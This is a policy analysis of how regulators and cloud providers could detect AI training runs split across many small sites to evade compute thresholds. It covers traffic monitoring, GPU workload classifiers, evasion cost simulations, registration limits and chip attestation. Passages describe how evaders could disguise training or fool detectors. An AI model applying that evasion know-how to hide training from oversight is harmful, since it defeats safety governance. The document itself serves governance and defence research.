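The workers in a split run have to exchange updates, and Seferis and Fist expect this traffic to reveal the run. They argue that even a thousandfold reduction in traffic would leave a detectable amount, and that the exchanges would form a regular pattern. They also say that ordinary training exchanges no data with the outside world, so a training job that does should look suspicious.

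According to Rahman, monitoring internet traffic appears to favor the evader, though the question needs more research. Most traffic is encrypted, so an observer can see its volume and route but not its content. In his simulations, a split run can pass 10^25 FLOP with less than 40 megabits per second per site, while the average US household can upload at 57. A determined developer could probably also make its traffic pattern hard to recognize. He rates monitoring by internet companies as very unlikely to work and moderately burdensome for everyone else.

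Much depends on where a provider sets D. Suppose the four accounts train a 400-billion-parameter model at the same time. At 2 bytes per parameter, a full update is 800 GB. With ordinary data parallelism and one step every 40 seconds, each site would send about 173,000 terabytes (TB) in 100 days. With a schedule like Covenant-72B's, which has 30 steps between exchanges and 73-fold compression, each site would send about 11 GB every 20 minutes, or 79 TB over the same period.

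The paper recommends estimating the ordinary amount and reducing it by a few orders of magnitude. The exact number matters a great deal:

| D as a share of ordinary traffic | D over 100 days | Detects the split run? |
|---|---|---|
| One thousandth | 173 TB | No |
| One ten-thousandth | 17 TB | Yes |

At the lower setting, a test based on volume alone would also flag some innocent developers. Anyone who sent a saved copy of the same model to another site once a day would transfer 80 TB, almost exactly as much as the split run.

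A provider that can see both ends of the connection could tell them apart. The saved copies go to a storage system, whereas the updates go to another large computing job. An internet company usually can't see this difference, and it accounts for much of the disagreement:

| Assumption | Seferis and Fist | Rahman |
|---|---|---|
| Observer | The cloud provider that hosts the chips | An authority or internet company outside the site |
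| Other evidence | Chip usage and the customer's identity | Little beyond volume and route |
| Size of each site | A large part of a leading training run | At most 16 H100-equivalents |

Each view is more convincing under its own assumptions. Four accounts with thousands of chips each are few enough to investigate one by one, and the provider already knows a lot about them. Hundreds of small private sites are much harder to detect. A site with 16 H100s running at 40% of their rated speed would take about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, and its traffic would not stand out from its neighbors'.

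A run divided between two cloud providers is neither the easiest nor the hardest kind to detect. Kryś and colleagues think it might be possible to detect one from how much data the chips exchange and which internet addresses they communicate with. But a provider needs the other company's records to confirm that the chips at the other end are also training.

Some of the evidence for the more optimistic view is now out of date. Seferis and Fist doubt that low-communication training will scale, citing experiments on models of up to 1 billion parameters. Covenant-72B has since reached 72 billion parameters, though it is still far below the legal limits. Seferis and Fist also acknowledge that their method would fail if developers could train the parts of a model almost independently and combine them at the end, because there would be very little network traffic to detect.

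Suspicious traffic is also more useful for deciding where to inspect than for proving a violation. *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Rahman works, notes that the operators of one small site could deny doing anything prohibited. Inspectors might find evidence there that links the site to the rest of the network.

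### Experiments on recognizing GPU jobs

Seferis and Fist base their argument on assumptions and don't report testing their algorithms on real jobs. They note that the public datasets don't represent the training of leading models.

One of those datasets comes from a computing system at MIT. *Developing a Series of AI Challenges for the United States* (2022) describes the hardware, which included 224 machines with two Nvidia V100 GPUs each. The records covered processor use, memory use and temperature over time. *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (2022) invited researchers to identify jobs from these records. The labeled part contained 3,430 jobs but more than 17,000 GPU recordings, because one job could use several GPUs.

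The labels covered ten neural network models. They could help a program learn to tell those networks apart, but distinguishing training from other uses of the cloud is a different task.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested the more relevant question of whether a GPU is training a model. They made 1,404 runs on nine Nvidia models, from a laptop GPU to the B200 data center chip:

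| Type of job | Runs | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 867 | Language models and image recognition, including disguised jobs |
| Using a trained model | 352 | Generating text or images, transcribing speech |
| Other | 185 | Scientific simulation, cryptocurrency mining, video processing |

Once a second, software recorded nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power, temperature and memory use. Reading them doesn't noticeably slow the job. The researchers then trained a random forest, a program that combines the votes of many simple decision trees (here, 400), to classify 30-second stretches of data.

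The classifier was right 98.2% of the time. It recognized 98.9% of training jobs and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other jobs. It was still more than 99% accurate on undisguised jobs run on a GPU model left out of its training data. Accuracy fell when users tried to hide their training, and ranged from 43% to 87% on the hardest disguises that the classifier had not seen.

Such a classifier can work partly because training uses roughly three times as much energy per token as only running the text through the model. The extra energy goes to calculating the gradient, which takes about twice as much computing as running the text through. However, an outside observer doesn't know how many tokens a job has processed, so the classifier also has to use patterns over time.

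A fixed limit on one hardware measurement would do much worse. The researchers compared how many calculations different jobs perform for each byte they move to or from memory. Of 286 setups that did no training, 101 fell within the range typical of training. Seferis and Fist's first algorithm uses three other measurements, but this result suggests that simple thresholds will flag a lot of ordinary AI use.

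The experiments used one machine at a time, with no more than eight GPUs. They left out some work that a real provider's customers would run, such as chatbots serving many users at once, and they didn't include training across distant sites. A classifier should still recognize each site's share of a split run as training, because the chips spend nearly all their time on normal training steps between exchanges with other sites. It could not tell whether two sites were training the same model, so a provider would still need identity or traffic records to count their shares together.

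#### Should the detector be secret?

The disguises that were hardest to detect in the experiment came from evaders who knew how the classifier worked. Rahman and Tajdari call this "a disaster scenario for governance", comparable to a developer stealing the detector from the authorities. *Whitebox evasion is the baseline for GPU workload*, a reply to their paper, argues that a treaty should normally assume evaders have this knowledge. Countries that don't trust each other would both need to inspect the detector, so they could learn how it works without stealing it.

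That objection is less serious for a cloud provider, which can keep its detector private and update it. For a treaty, the reply suggests publishing the method but keeping the measurement times secret. It also points out that an operator who controls a machine's software could falsify the readings. Cloud customers can't do this because they don't control the underlying system, but an authority monitoring a company's own data center would need readings protected from tampering.

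#### Estimating compute from power

Recognizing a training job doesn't establish its size. The number of chips and the length of the booking give an upper limit on the compute used, and power readings could narrow the estimate. The experiment in *FLOP around and find out* used two V100s to run 88 versions of a small training job on made-up text. The best method estimated the FLOP with a median error of 10.4%.

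Power was the only reading that helped. A simple formula had a median error of 12.9% using power alone and 15.1% when it also used memory activity and traffic between the chips. This is convenient for inspectors, because a power meter is much easier to install than equipment that monitors the links between chips.

In tests with jobs designed to mislead the estimator, its median error rose to about 25%, and it underestimated one job by 41%. A 41% underestimate would make the 1.6×10^26 FLOP in the four-account example look like about 9.4×10^25, which is below the limit. The tests used only two old chips, so the error in a large data center could be quite different.

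### Privacy

Chip readings reveal much less than the customer's code or data would. Lu (2025), in *Compute Monitoring*, warns of serious constitutional problems in the United States if monitoring requires access to encrypted user data or forces companies to build ways to decrypt it. Lu cites the Fourth Amendment's protection against unreasonable searches and the First Amendment's protection of free speech. A system that records only power, temperature and chip use should be easier to defend, because it doesn't read what customers store or write.

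These readings can still expose trade secrets. Rahman and Tajdari cite an earlier experiment in which the magnetic field around a GPU's power cable revealed the structure of a neural network. *FLOP around and find out* cites another in which researchers extracted information about a model's parameters from heat and power measurements. The risk grows as the readings become more detailed and are kept longer, so providers should store summaries of old jobs and delete the second-by-second readings.

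Traffic records raise a separate concern because they show which organizations communicate with each other and when. A provider could limit this exposure by comparing traffic only between jobs large enough to be part of a regulated run.

### The cost of false alarms

Seferis and Fist would rather flag too many jobs than too few, and they assume this will be manageable because only a few companies can train leading models. But their thresholds apply to every large customer, including those that never train a model.

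Even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when violations are rare. Suppose customers declare that 10,000 jobs involve no training, and 10 of those declarations are false. With the error rates from the experiment, the classifier would flag all or nearly all of the 10, along with about 306 honestly declared jobs. About 3% of the flagged jobs would be violations. A provider could ignore brief alarms, but a legitimate job that resembles training all day would keep triggering alarms.

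The harm to those 306 customers depends on how the provider responds. If it suspends a job on 1,000 chips for a day, at an assumed price of $2 per chip per hour, the customer loses $48,000 worth of computing and possibly a service that its own users rely on. Asking the customer for an explanation would do far less harm. Rahman and Tajdari point out that the classifier's sensitivity is adjustable, and that a regulator looking for secret training would probably set it higher than a provider that wants to avoid disturbing its customers.

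Providers also have little financial reason to investigate thoroughly. If checking a flagged job costs $50,000 and one in 1,000 flagged jobs breaks the law, a provider spends $50 million for each violation it finds. It would voluntarily spend that much only if it expected to lose more by missing a violation. If better detection raised the share of flagged jobs that break the law to one in 100, the cost per violation found would fall to $5 million.

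A provider could keep checks manageable by doing them in stages. It would first add up each customer's compute, then use chip readings to rule out jobs that clearly aren't training. Next it would ask the remaining customers what they were doing, and compare traffic or request an inspection only if their answers didn't match the records. Suspending a job should require stronger evidence than an alarm from the classifier, unless the danger is urgent.

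## Simulated evasion costs and the case for registering smaller clusters

Cloud providers have no records of a developer that owns its chips and spreads them over many small private sites. In May 2026, Rahman published a simulation of what such a developer would have to spend to train a model above the legal compute thresholds. In the simulation, every site stays below 16 H100-equivalents, the size above which a proposed treaty would require registration. The results can help governments decide what size of cluster must be registered, but they are less reliable for larger training runs.

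### The treaty's registration line

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a treaty led by the United States and China. Like Rahman, they work at MIRI. The treaty would:

- ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP
- ban further training of existing models above 10^23 FLOP
- require approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22 FLOP.

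These limits are strict. DeepSeek-V3 took about 3×10^24 FLOP, so the treaty would have banned it.

Any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents would have to be in a declared facility that inspectors can visit. That threshold is about 6,300 times lower than the one in Executive Order 14110. Governments would have 120 days to submit a register of the chips' locations, types, numbers and connections, and would update it at least every 90 days.

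Scher and colleagues chose 16 H100s partly because few individuals own that many, and 16 cost about $500,000 in total in 2025. They calculate that 16 H100s would take two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. This is shorter than the five years estimated earlier because they assume 8-bit arithmetic at half the rated speed. However, small clusters may be hard to find. Scher and colleagues expect authorities to locate sites with 10,000 chips fairly easily, are unsure about 1,000, and think sites with fewer than 100 could be quite difficult.

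Splitting a training run across small sites would not make it legal. The treaty's definition of a cluster includes chips "networked to perform workloads together", and its ban on large training runs applies wherever the chips are. Rahman's simulation tests whether a developer could afford to break the rules in a way that is hard to detect.

### How the simulation measures compute

The developer in the simulation has an ordinary internet line of 100 megabits a second at each site and up to 740 days to finish. The time limit comes from this formula:

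T = 1 / (g_H + g_S + g_I)

If a run takes longer than T, a competitor who starts later with better chips and more money will overtake it. T depends on how fast hardware and training methods improve and budgets grow each year. At today's rates, it is about 4.5 months. Rahman expects progress to slow sharply under a treaty, which would make a two-year run worthwhile.

The simulation then uses three measures of compute:

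1. **Nominal compute** is the number of operations the chips perform in training.
2. **Local-equivalent compute** is the amount that a single data center would need for the same training progress. It equals nominal compute × η, where η is the efficiency of split training.
3. **Quality-adjusted compute** is the amount that would produce an equally good model in a single data center, with the best choice of model size. It equals local-equivalent compute × χ.

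Efficiency, η, is the product of several factors. One accounts for exchanging updates infrequently, and Rahman models it as 1 − α × log₁₀(H), where H is the number of steps between exchanges. For a model with 250 billion parameters, α is about 0.05, so exchanging every 50 steps leaves about 91% of the compute useful. Compressing the updates loses another 1%. The largest loss usually comes from averaging copies of the model that have learned from different text. The factor for this loss ranges from 0.90 to 0.15, depending on the run. Efficiency falls further if no site can hold the whole model and several have to share it.

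The second adjustment, χ, accounts for the limited memory of small sites. The Chinchilla scaling law, published in 2022, gives the best balance between a model's size and the amount of text it learns from for any amount of compute. A developer confined to small sites has to train a smaller model on more text than is optimal, so part of the compute adds little to the model's performance.

### The cost of passing each threshold

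Rahman's costs cover the chips, servers and networking, but not electricity, buildings or staff. The nominal figures below follow from his efficiency values.

| Threshold | Nominal compute | Local-equivalent | Quality-adjusted | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 (proposed treaty) | 1.6×10^24 | 1.3×10^24 | 1.3×10^24 | $1.6 million |
| 10^25 (EU) | 2.7×10^25 | 1.0×10^25 | 6.4×10^24 | $31 million |
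| 10^26 (California) | 2.5×10^26 | 1.0×10^26 | 2.1×10^25 | $3.8 billion |

A large company could easily afford the first two amounts. At 10^25 FLOP, split training costs about three times as much as training in one place, but the extra $20 million or so is a weak deterrent for a developer determined to avoid oversight.

These prices are for the local-equivalent column, but the legal thresholds apply to the operations actually performed, which are in the nominal column. A developer with the $31 million of hardware would therefore pass the EU threshold after about nine months, not two years. Someone who wanted only to pass a legal threshold could spend less than the table suggests, but would get a weaker model.

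Rahman also says that six-month runs would still exceed the thresholds by wide margins, but that would take more hardware than the table allows for. In six months, the $31 million setup would perform about 6.7×10^24 operations, which is above the treaty's limit but below the EU's.

The quality-adjusted figures are more reassuring for regulators. Going from the second threshold to the third multiplies the cost by 124 but quality-adjusted compute by only 3.3. By Rahman's figures, the $3.8 billion run has a quality-adjusted total of 2.1×10^25 FLOP, less than a third of the 6.6×10^25 that Epoch AI estimates for GPT-5. These figures don't support his conclusion that split training could produce models "as capable as current frontier models".

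The comparison is a little unfair, because developers often train small models past the formula's optimum to make them cheaper to use. Adjusting GPT-5's total in the same way might shrink it too. But lower running costs justify only moderate overtraining, and the model in the $3.8 billion run would train on 51 times the ideal amount of text for its size.

There may not be enough text for that. Rahman acknowledges that he assumes an unlimited supply, and says the largest runs would need tens of trillions of tokens. But his own figures of 180 billion parameters and 2.54×10^26 operations imply about 235 trillion tokens (2.54×10^26 ÷ (6 × 1.8×10^11)). By the same formula, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B used about 16 trillion. The developer would have to repeat the same text many times, which makes each pass less useful.

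### How far the results go beyond the evidence

Rahman fitted the efficiency factors to published experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies of the model. By his account, the simulation extrapolates them to models 10 to 300 times as large and to up to 250 times as many copies. This extrapolation is the simulation's main weakness, and it affects the three thresholds differently.

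The simulated run past 10^24 is close to what people have already done. It needs about three times the nominal compute of Covenant-72B, the largest real run of this type, and its model is only slightly larger. The run past 10^25 needs 56 times as much compute as Covenant-72B, and the run past 10^26 needs more than 500 times as much.

Covenant-72B is also the best check on the simulation. Rahman built the first version before Covenant-72B appeared, and assumed that developers could compress updates 16-fold. Covenant-72B achieved 146-fold compression with little apparent loss of quality, so the assumption was too low. Rahman then raised the default to 150-fold, which makes the simulation more realistic but means that Covenant-72B is no longer an independent test of the compression setting.

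If the simulation starts from 2-byte values, its updates are half the size they should be, because Covenant-72B's settings compress such values only about 73-fold. Correcting this would raise the cost modestly, since doubling the size of an update is like halving the connection speed. At 47 megabits a second, the average upload speed in China, the run that exceeds 10^25 FLOP costs $34 million instead of $31 million.

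Epoch AI's separate estimate that eight workers need about 1.5 times as much compute as one is also close to Rahman's. Rahman's simulated run with seven sites is about 60% efficient, so it needs about 1.7 times as much compute. Both estimates are probably based on the same few experiments, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

Estimates for the largest runs are sensitive to small changes in the assumptions. When eight sites share each copy of the model, they have to compress the partial results they send one another. Assuming a more pessimistic value for the loss from this compression reduces the estimated quality-adjusted compute at 2,000 sites by 49%. Rahman describes the exact figures above 10^26 FLOP as very uncertain.

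The policy conclusion for the middle threshold could hold even if the cost estimate is much too low. If split training were half as efficient as Rahman thinks, passing 10^25 FLOP would cost at least twice as much, but many companies could still afford $60 million or even $100 million. The $3.8 billion figure is reliable only as a sign that the largest runs would be extremely expensive.

### A second limit, on memory

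Some chips have far more memory than others of similar speed, so a site can stay below a registration threshold based only on speed and still hold a large model, which reduces the losses from splitting. Rahman therefore recommends also registering clusters that have more than 1,280 gigabytes (GB) of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory built into AI chips. This is the amount in 16 H100s.

In the simulation, registering smaller clusters reduces the largest model that fits at an unregistered site from 240 billion parameters to about 91 billion. A developer then needs about five times as many sites to train a model of the same quality, and the cost of passing 10^25 FLOP rises by about 50%, to roughly $46 million.

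The memory limit doesn't change the other two costs, because the cheapest setups for 10^24 and 10^26 in Rahman's results already stay within 1,280 GB. A developer could still break the treaty's own ban with $1.6 million of hardware. The best argument for the limit is that it requires more sites in the middle range. Each site needs premises, deliveries and staff, which gives investigators another chance to notice the operation.

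The paper contradicts itself about the limit. It recommends 1,280 GB but later says that only clusters with 4,000 GB or more, "usually 17 or more specialized AI chips", would need to register. The lower figure must be intended, because 17 H100s have 1,360 GB, 4,000 GB would take 50, and the modeled effect on cost depends on the lower limit. The 4,000 GB figure also matches an example elsewhere in the paper, so it may be a slip.

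Rahman describes the treaty's threshold as based on speed alone, but the text by Scher and colleagues also counts memory above 1,280 GB. The memory limit was either already in the treaty when Rahman wrote or added later.

#### Who would have to register

Rahman expects registration to place little burden on ordinary users, because research workstations and standard eight-chip servers with 640 GB of memory fall below both limits. That is true of H100 servers but not of newer ones. By his figures for Nvidia's GB200, eight chips of that generation equal about 18 H100s and have 1,536 GB of memory, so one server would exceed both limits. The organizers of Covenant-72B expected each participant to bring at least eight of the closely related B200s, so every participant would have had to register.

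He also says graphics rendering sites would stay well below the limit because their cards use a different kind of memory. But the treaty counts every type of accelerator memory and measures speed by TPP, which overstates the speed of gaming cards. A studio with 38 RTX 5090s would exceed the limit.

### Rahman's ratings of other measures

Rahman also rates several other ways to prevent or discover split training. The ratings are his own judgment, and only those for bandwidth and memory draw directly on the simulation.

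| Measure | Against private developers | Against states | Burden on others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caps on internet bandwidth | High | Low | Extreme |
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Whistleblower rewards | High | Low | Very low |
| Memory limit | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Surprise inspections | Medium | Medium | Low |

He recommends all of them except bandwidth caps. Financial intelligence, the use of payment and purchase records to find suspicious buyers, has no rating, but he considers it very well suited to the problem.

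#### Bandwidth caps

In the simulation, bandwidth caps would raise the cost of evasion more than any other measure. Training past 10^25 FLOP costs $31 million at 100 megabits a second, $119 million at 30 and $2.8 billion at 10. Rahman nevertheless calls caps "likely ineffective" elsewhere in the paper. Both claims can hold if the costs were estimated for a cap that nobody can escape. In practice, a site with hundreds of thousands of dollars' worth of chips can pay for a better connection, and there are too many internet customers to check. Capping everyone at 10 megabits a second would leave American homes with less than a fifth of their average upload speed, which no government is likely to accept.

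#### Chip registries

A chip registry would record who owns each AI chip and when it is sold or scrapped. It suits this problem because split training is inefficient and so needs more chips in total. Under the treaty, tracking would begin at the factory, governments would give 14 days' notice before moving chips, and a broken chip would stay on the register until inspectors certified its destruction.

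Chips already sold are the main gap. Rahman notes that developers can combine old and new chips in one run, so runs could include unregistered hardware for years. His rating also assumes that chips can confirm their location, and he doesn't say how well a registry would work if they can't. The low burden rating is also open to dispute, as Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill* reports industry warnings that mandatory tracking would discourage foreign buyers and help Chinese competitors.

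#### Whistleblower rewards

Running hundreds of sites takes many people to buy, install and repair equipment, and any of them could report the operation. Programs that reward informants also need no new technology. The usual model is the US Securities and Exchange Commission's program, which pays informants 10% to 30% of the resulting penalties. According to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Issue Brief*, the SEC program has helped generate more than $6 billion in penalties over a decade.

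The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would create a similar program for violations of US export controls. *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* sets out the main terms:

- Informants would receive 10% to 30% of the fines collected.
- The Bureau of Industry and Security would have 120 days to open a secure website for reports.
- Credible reports would lead to an investigation within 60 days.
- Employers could not punish staff for lawful reports.

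PolicyRisk's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, a summary of the House version, adds that the fine must exceed $1 million and that foreigners could claim rewards. An informant would receive between $500,000 and $1.5 million from a $5 million fine.

The Senate passed the bill on May 20, 2026, according to Congress Docket's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*. *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026), from Senator Mark Warner's office, describes the vote as unanimous. The bill then went to the House, where a committee had approved a companion bill 43 to 1 in April, according to wtfvote.us' *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*.

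Congress could also add this bill to the annual defense bill. In November, The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) listed three chip bills in the Senate's version, but not this one. If it is not law when the new Congress begins on January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

The bill would help only with split runs that use illegally exported chips. Rahman suggests a parallel program for unauthorized training, but that would first need a law making some training unauthorized. Rewards may also work less well than his "high" rating implies. A run just above 10^24 FLOP would need only a few people, and a technician who installs servers may not know their purpose. A foreign government running its own project would probably not pay a fine, which would leave no money for a reward.

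#### Surprise inspections

Evidence at one site can lead inspectors to the others, but Rahman recommends visiting suspected sites at the same time, because training runs that use newer methods can continue when some sites drop out.

As a precedent, he cites 18 inspections a year by the United States and Russia of each other's nuclear facilities from 2011 to 2022. But 18 was the yearly maximum for each side under the New START treaty, and inspections stopped in 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic. They also took place at declared bases, so they provide little evidence about the harder task of finding undeclared sites.

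The proposed AI treaty also has a political weakness. Its Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, must approve surprise inspections by consensus, so either country could block an inspection of its own sites unless the inspection rules make an exception.

#### Financial intelligence

Recent smuggling cases suggest that Rahman is too optimistic in arguing that purchases worth millions or billions of dollars are easy to detect when private companies in market economies make them. The sponsors of the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act cite reports of at least eight Chinese smuggling networks with transactions above $100 million each, more than three times the cost of the simulated run past 10^25. Hindustan Times reports that US officials have been investigating since 2024 whether Megaspeed, a Singapore company, diverted Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed says it follows the law,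 and the case was still open in November 2026.

Investigators eventually noticed these deals, so financial records are useful. But a split run could finish before an investigation does, and a $1.6 million order would attract much less attention.

### Where to draw the line

A registration threshold of 16 H100-equivalents makes sense only alongside a ban at about 10^24 FLOP. Countries whose duties begin at 10^25 FLOP or higher could require registration at 100 H100-equivalents, with a matching memory limit of 8,000 GB. A site of that size, running at 40% of its rated speed, would alone need about eight years to reach 10^25 FLOP. The higher threshold would exempt single servers and most university laboratories, and match the level suggested earlier for cloud providers' reports. It is also close to the smallest size that Scher and colleagues think authorities can find without great difficulty.

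The disadvantage is that larger unregistered sites make split training cheaper, and Rahman's published results don't show by how much at this size. His simulator is public and lets users change the size of each site, so a government could estimate the difference before choosing a threshold. It should also review the threshold regularly, because each new generation of chips puts more computing power and memory into a single server.

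## Attestation and location checks built into chips

A register of clusters is only as accurate as the information owners provide. Engineers have proposed adding checks to the chips themselves, so that an authority could query a chip's identity, location or work and get a response the owner can't easily forge. Nvidia already sells some of this technology. The rest exists mostly as designs and security analyses.

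Suppose a developer trains one model on 400 chips near Singapore and 400 in Germany. An authority might want to know whether each chip is genuine, where it is, what it is running and which other chips it is training with.

| Mechanism | Genuine? | Where? | Running what? | With which chips? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed report | Yes | No | Control software, and perhaps later the job | No |
| Timed replies | Yes | Within a maximum distance | No | No |
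| Expiring license | Yes | Only if location is a condition | Only a maximum amount of computing | No |
| Log of model snapshots | If the chip signs it | No | Yes, with the developer's records | Sometimes |
| Processor that monitors the chip's connections | Yes | With timed replies | Yes | In principle |

Only an answer in the last column could show that the two sites belong to the same training run.

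### How a chip signs a statement

Attestation, a chip's signed statement about itself, relies on a private key, which creates signatures, and a matching public key, which lets others check them. Nvidia's H100 already has the necessary parts, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. A typical check works like this:

1. In the factory, the manufacturer fuses a private key into the chip and keeps a record of the public key.
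2. When the chip starts, it checks the manufacturer's signature on its firmware (the built-in control software) and computes a hash of it. A hash is a short code that changes completely if any part of the input changes.
3. The authority sends the chip a new random number.
4. The chip puts the random number, its identity and the hash into a report and signs it with the private key.
5. The authority checks the signature, confirms that the report contains the number it just sent, and compares the hash with a list of approved versions.

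Attestation shows that a genuine chip is running approved firmware, but the firmware can be the same whether the chip is running a chatbot or training a model. Proving more about the workload requires a trusted execution environment, a protected area that even the machine's owner can't read or change. A developer could use one to prove that a training run stayed below a compute threshold without revealing the model.

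*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* puts chip-based attestation at the research stage, partly because the protected areas on GPUs did not yet support jobs spread over several chips. That limit may be out of date, since it comes from an earlier design paper, which also reported that Nvidia had suggested adding support in its next generation. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) treats it as an open question whether these protected areas can reliably attest to a specific chip's identity or the data it is processing.

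The H100 also has counters for its operations and for the data crossing its links. If the chip signed these readings, they would be harder to falsify than the unsigned usage data that cloud providers collect. But engineers designed the counters for debugging, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates them the weakest of three possible ways to meter compute when the chip's owner wants to cheat.

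### How reply times limit a chip's location

A chip can't simply state its position, because it has no independent way of knowing it. A delay-based check uses a server at a known place. The server sends a random number, the chip signs it and sends it back, and the server measures the time. Since no signal travels faster than light, the chip can be no farther away than:

maximum distance = c × (t − p) / 2

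Here *c* is the speed of light (about 300 kilometers per millisecond), *t* is the time until the reply arrives, and *p* is the shortest time in which the chip can produce a signature. If a server in Singapore gets a reply after 4 milliseconds, not counting *p*, the chip is within 600 kilometers. Mainland China is more than 2,000 kilometers from Singapore, so the chip can't be there. Each server's maximum distance defines a circle around it, and with several servers, the chip must lie where the circles overlap.

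A slow reply proves much less, because the chip could be far away or the network could be busy. Delays can make a chip look farther away than it is, but not closer. The result also depends on the private key staying inside the chip, and a determined owner might still defeat the check.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* summarizes an analysis by Brass and Aarne, who think several dozen servers would be enough and estimate a total cost below $1 million over several years. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is usually enough to identify a chip's country, but not the building it is in.

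Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, objects that owners could fool or disable simple location checks. This objection is weaker against checks that time a chip's replies than against software that looks up an internet address, and an authority with a chip registry would notice if a chip stopped responding. Hoefer's other objection, that a chip's location doesn't show who is using it or for what, is harder to answer. A GPU in Singapore could be serving an American company's customers or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China.

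### Licenses that expire

A time-limited license would let an authority control a chip after its sale. The chip generates a random number, and the authority returns a signed license containing that number and a computing allowance. The chip checks the signature against a public key stored permanently in its circuits. It then deducts from the allowance as it computes, and slows down or stops when the allowance runs out.

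A design by Petrie spreads thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each able to disable an essential part of it. Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. Researchers at RAND describe a milder version called offline licensing, in which a GPU with an expired license falls to 1% of its normal performance. Intel has already sold processors with features that customers unlock by license.

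An H100 running at 40% of its rated speed performs about 10^21 FLOP in 30 days. If each license covered that amount, a run of 10^25 FLOP would use up about 10,000 of them. The authority would notice if a single owner requested that many. But if 50 owners each requested 200, the authority could not tell from the licenses alone whether they were training one model together or 50 separate ones.

With 30-day licenses, a developer could continue a run for up to a month after the authority decided to stop it. Daily licenses would let the authority stop a run sooner, but a failure at the licensing office could shut down everyone's computers, including those of hospitals and banks.

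### Recording which chips train together

In 2023 Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips keep evidence of the training they do. Firmware on each chip would occasionally hash a snapshot of the model's weights and store the hash or send it to a trusted server. Inspectors would later collect the logs from a sample of chips. The developer would have to produce a training record that explained the hashes, and inspectors could repeat short stretches of the training to see whether they got the same result. To protect secrets, they would do this on a cluster that both sides trusted.

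The number of chips to inspect depends on the share that took part in the run. If a fraction *f* of all chips took part, a random sample of *n* chips includes at least one of them with probability 1 − (1 − f)^n. For a run that used 1% of the chips in a country, a sample of about 300 gives a 95% chance. A run on 3,000 H100s would use only about 0.02% of the 15.7 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI counted worldwide, so the same chance would require a sample of about 15,700.

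Finding one chip does not automatically lead to the others. In low-communication training, the workers hold identical parameters at the start of each round, so chips in Singapore and Germany that store the same part of the model would produce the same hash. Repeated matches on a model that was still changing would be strong evidence of joint training. (A single match could just mean that both sites had downloaded the same public model.)

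But once the workers start training alone, their parameters differ, and so do the hashes. With 30 steps between exchanges, as in Covenant-72B, two snapshots taken at the same random moment would match only about one time in 30. The machines in the Pluralis run averaged only part of their parameters at a time, so their hashes would probably never match. Inspectors could compare the full snapshots instead, but for a 70-billion-parameter model, hourly snapshots over 100 days would take up 336 terabytes.

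Shavit's method needs changes to work for training that is split across workers, such as taking a snapshot each time a worker receives an update. Shavit left developing secure and efficient protocols to future work.

A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, could provide more direct evidence. In this design by Petrie and colleagues, a second processor sits beside the AI chip in a tamper-resistant enclosure and monitors all instructions and data going in and out. It can count operations without double-counting, record which data the developer used, and sign the results.

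Because the processor authenticates the data that leaves the chip, it could also help identify the participants in a run. Each processor would sign outgoing updates, and the processors at other sites would record the sender of each update they received. Each update could also carry a running total of the compute used, much like the compute record suggested earlier for finished models. Contributions from any chips without the processor would be missing from the record.

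Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is technically feasible, but expect early versions to compromise on security. It is also unclear how much the extra processor would slow the chip, since all traffic has to pass through it. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) has a less ambitious aim, which is for chips to produce trustworthy measurements of a job's size or running time while keeping its contents private. These measurements would help an authority add up compute, but would not help it link the sites.

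### Would fixed sets block split training?

Another proposal, a "fixed set" rule, would let a chip use fast links only to an approved group of other chips, called a pod. One version, which began with a request for comment from the Bureau of Industry and Security, would limit communication outside the pod to less than 1 gigabyte per second (GB/s).

Rahman says fixed sets would block low-communication training. That could be true if chips were unable to send anything useful outside the set, but a limit of 1 GB/s is far too generous. It is 80 times the speed of the 100-megabit internet line in the earlier examples. Even if a whole pod shared a single connection at that speed, the delays would be short:

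| Data to send | Size | Time at 1 GB/s |
|---|---|---|
| Compressed update, 70 billion parameters | 1.9 GB | About 2 seconds |
| The same update, uncompressed | 140 GB | About 140 seconds |
| Partial results in the Pluralis run, before compression | 0.084 GB | About 0.08 seconds |

With 20 minutes of computing between exchanges, sending even the uncompressed update would take up only about 10% of the total time.

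The limit would have to be about 0.0016 GB/s, roughly 600 times lower, for sending the compressed update to take as long as the computing. Chips that only run a chatbot might still be usable, because text needs very little bandwidth. But loading a 140 GB model would take about a day, and work with video or large scientific datasets would become impractical. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the literature contains no quantitative analysis of a bandwidth limit that would prevent leading training runs while allowing legitimate high-performance computing.

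A small pod also limits the size of the model each worker can train, much like the memory limit on unregistered clusters. At 16 bytes per parameter, 16 H100s can hold a model of about 80 billion parameters, before allowing for working memory. Developers can exceed this limit by dividing a model among pods, as Pluralis divided one among machines.

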